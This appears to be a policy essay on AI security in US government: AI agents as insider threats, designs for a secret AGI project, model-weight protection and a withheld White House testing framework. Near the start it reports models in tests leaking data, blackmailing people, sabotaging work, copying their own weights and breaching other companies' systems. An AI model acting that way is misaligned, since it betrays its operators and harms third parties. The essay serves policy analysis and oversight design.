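An AI agent can open files, write programs and send messages, so it needs an account. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network report in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) that models now run at the Pentagon's Impact Level 6, for Secret data, and Impact Level 7, for more sensitive data. Pentagon staff can also create agents that handle the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

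The government generally defines an insider threat as the use of authorized access to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly". Pistillo and colleagues argue that an AI model can have such access and use it to do harm. Yet most of the rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so a security office could follow them carefully and never examine an AI agent. This gap seems fairly easy to close, and agencies should close it before they give AI agents access to compartments.

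In laboratory tests, models have leaked information, blackmailed people, sabotaged work and tried to copy their own weights. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests do not show how a model will behave in ordinary use. Later incidents have made the danger more concrete. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August Meta became the third large AI company to say that a model had breached another company's systems during testing. A classified network has no connection to the public internet, but a model running on it could still try to reach other people's files there.

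Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test a model in conditions like those of its intended job, monitor it continuously, and decide in advance what behavior would end its access. This is sound advice, but they exaggerate when they call models "functionally indistinguishable" from human insiders. Security officers vet people by looking at their debts, foreign ties and past conduct, and then rely partly on the fear of prison. None of these methods works on software. But an agency can give a model thousands of staged opportunities to misbehave before granting it an account, and can record everything it does afterwards. Copies of a model also share the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest.

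Existing rules on accounts would be simple to extend. Each agent should have its own account, so that the logs record whether Pruitt or her agent opened a file. It should have access only to what its task requires, and only until the task ends. An agent that formats her tables does not need every intercept she can read. Monitoring will be harder, because an agent may open thousands of files an hour as part of its normal work. Snowden's copying went unnoticed largely because his normal work also involved handling many files.

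### Designs for a secret project

A finished model can run on a classified network while the research that produced it stays at the company. Some people want the government to control the research too. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work.

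Two reports and a task force have since considered what such a project would need. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Harris and Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists, including researchers at leading laboratories and former special forces operators. They were most concerned about theft and sabotage by China. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes that the government runs a project and asks how to keep it from causing a catastrophe. She takes no position on whether the government should run one.

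According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, about 50 people from AI companies, data centers, chip suppliers and the national security world are writing a standard for RAND's highest level of protection for model weights. They want American laboratories to be able to reach that level within three to six months of deciding to, whether or not the government takes over.

Staffing would be the most painful part of a secret project. Harris and Harris write that a large share of researchers at American frontier laboratories are Chinese nationals. They consider people with family or financial ties to mainland China, including U.S. citizens, a possible source for Chinese intelligence. A project that excluded everyone with such ties would lose many of its best candidates. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that, by one measure, nearly half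 of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. The measure is based on where researchers earned their first degrees, so it includes people who have since become Americans.

Some Americans would also refuse to join. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would go to a startup rather than live in rural North Dakota. The scientists at Los Alamos accepted isolation during a world war, and few private companies were competing to hire them.

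Hastings-Woodhouse focuses more on what staff could do if they thought the work was dangerous. She suggests a dissent channel that must resolve complaints, not just record them, and a representative who could argue for employees who want to stay anonymous. She also suggests protecting whistleblowers who reasonably believe that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That standard would matter most in a dispute like Snowden's, where superiors had already approved the program.

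Harris and Harris would build a new data center and design security into it from the start. After visiting an existing center with former special forces operators, they concluded that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for more than six months. One operator had put the cost of a strike at under $20,000, and the center's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. The brothers also worry about the equipment inside, because one Taiwanese company makes 70 percent of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server and keep running when it is off. Moving production of such parts to the United States or its allies would take years.

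If those lead times are right, the SL5 Task Force can meet its goal of three to six months only if somebody has already built the facilities and found trustworthy suppliers. A laboratory could prepare its software and procedures in advance, but it could not set up a secure supply chain in an emergency. The task force thinks companies will probably not reach Level 5 before AI can automate much of AI research.

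Compartments could be small if the project only had to protect weights. Harris and Harris start from RAND's 2024 study, which called for storing weights on a completely isolated network. Sella Nevo, who led that study, told AI Frontiers that most laboratory work does not require direct access to a frontier model's full weights, so only small groups would have to work under the strictest rules. This argument does not extend to algorithmic insights, because more people need to understand them. For that reason, RAND's later design for ISL5 puts teams in separate buildings.

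Hastings-Woodhouse wants safety information to travel quickly. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at fixed intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. For emergencies, she proposes a channel like CRITIC, the system the government set up to carry urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. According to a declassified CIA report, CRITIC cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. She would also have separate teams pursue different safety methods and meet regularly to compare results. The project would lose most of the benefit of this arrangement if it put each team in a sealed compartment.

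On outside review, Harris and Harris say that a project needs safeguards like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. That chain is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because two-person rules restrain the officers who handle American nuclear weapons but the president alone can order their use. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over decisions such as training a new model or giving a system more permissions. Internal auditors would examine how the project managed risks, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. Her board would be a much stronger check, provided the president could not dismiss members who voted no.

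### What Congress has enacted

Congress has not created any such project. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, it directed the Pentagon to develop physical and cybersecurity requirements for its AI suppliers, with attention to insider threats and theft. In the act's intelligence provisions, it also directed the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft by capable foreign actors. Neither the requirements nor the guidance binds companies without defense contracts.

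The president might be able to start a project without waiting for Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the government control the distribution of important supplies and require companies to accept defense contracts. The government could reserve so many chips for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts. Even if it does, Congress would have to fund the work and could demand oversight in return.

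### The dispute over oversight

The best argument for a classified project is that private laboratories cannot keep out a determined foreign government. Harris and Harris wrote that all of them were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). Insiders had told the brothers in an earlier investigation that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Most of the brothers' witnesses are anonymous and many passages are redacted, so readers cannot judge how much of this is firsthand knowledge. The security reviews reported in December 2026 support their view that the laboratories are vulnerable, but do not show how often thefts have succeeded.

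Supporters can also argue that government control would bring more oversight than companies have now. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that the government did not really know what was happening inside the laboratories. Officials have since learned more through voluntary testing and their response to recent incidents. Still, a chief executive can start a secret project without telling any member of Congress, whereas even a waived special access program must be disclosed to a few members.

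Critics of a secret project fear concentrated power more than ordinary mismanagement. A single project could give the president, and whoever the president trusts, control of the most capable AI in the country. Harris and Harris share this fear, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants plans in case insiders try to seize power. Compartments would make such an attempt harder to notice, because an engineer who saw one suspicious change to a model might not know what other teams had changed. The phone-records ruling against the NSA suggests that officials who approve a secret program are poor judges of its legality.

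Secrecy would also narrow the debate about safety. Researchers disagree widely about how hard it will be to make very capable AI do what people intend. A classified project would have to act on some view, and most of the people who could show the view was wrong would not have access to the project's evidence. Cleared reviewers could help, but the government would choose them, and they could not publish the details other scientists would need to check their conclusions.

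A project with allies might lose fewer foreign researchers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield, proposes a US-led public-private partnership that would train frontier models at a few heavily protected sites. Belfield argues that this would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a purely national project. The partnership could also make it easier to admit British or Japanese researchers, because special access programs can already accept people whom friendly governments nominate. It would do little for Chinese researchers, and each new member government would bring its own insiders.

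None of these designs solves the problem of using the model afterwards. Harris and Harris want ordinary Americans to eventually share in the benefits of superintelligence. But Nevo said in 2025 that nobody had a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet without letting attackers extract sensitive information, including its weights. Unless engineers found a better defense, the government would have to choose between protecting its most capable model and letting the public use it.

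### The undisclosed framework of August 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Companies may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not authorize compulsory licenses or require a report to Congress.

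On August 4 the White House reviewed a voluntary framework for this testing with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to regulating such important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". Forlini could not establish whether officials wanted secrecy for national security, to avoid outside comment, or for some other reason.

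The companies may also have felt less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. In June, according to Forlini, the government had effectively taken two Anthropic models off the market by imposing export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models returned. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors light regulation, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Companies outside the meeting had a more practical complaint, that they knew too little about the process to decide whether to join it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview.

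A Semafor columnist offered a milder explanation, that "there isn’t a ball to hide yet" because methods for testing AI are so immature. This may well have been true in early August. It was less convincing by September 10, because the White House had finalized the framework in August and still not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

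Keeping the test questions secret is easy to defend. If the government published them, companies could train their models to pass, and criminals might learn from some questions how to attack a power grid. Publishing the rules about who takes part, how long reviews last and how trusted partners qualify would carry much less risk. Trump's order calls the benchmarking process classified, but not the framework. The White House seems to have repeated the mistake that the Pentagon's inspector general found in Timber Wind, where officials extended special secrecy to a whole program without adequately justifying it.

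Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging the tests. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the public could not assess the quality of the benchmarks or see who was shaping the framework, according to the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

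Other sources of independent advice have weakened too. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from British government testers until it was sure that American systems were secure, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The Commerce Department's small center for testing AI models has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its scientists may still do careful work, but the public has less evidence of it. In *AP sources* (2026), a November story carried by PBS News, the Associated Press reported that officials had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

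The administration has been more open about what it expects from companies. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a public commitment in September to independent audits and strong internal controls. The government has not accepted a similar audit of its own tests.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. She proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, which would provide an outside check without publishing the classified material. These centers already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on AI companies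 for money. Liu also wants the government's standards institute to publish the criteria for trusted partners.

Her plan would cost little and could begin soon, but the research centers get much of their work from the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to find a technical mistake in a benchmark, but might be slower to tell an important customer that it should not be running the test. If they did object, Congress would need to hear it from them directly.
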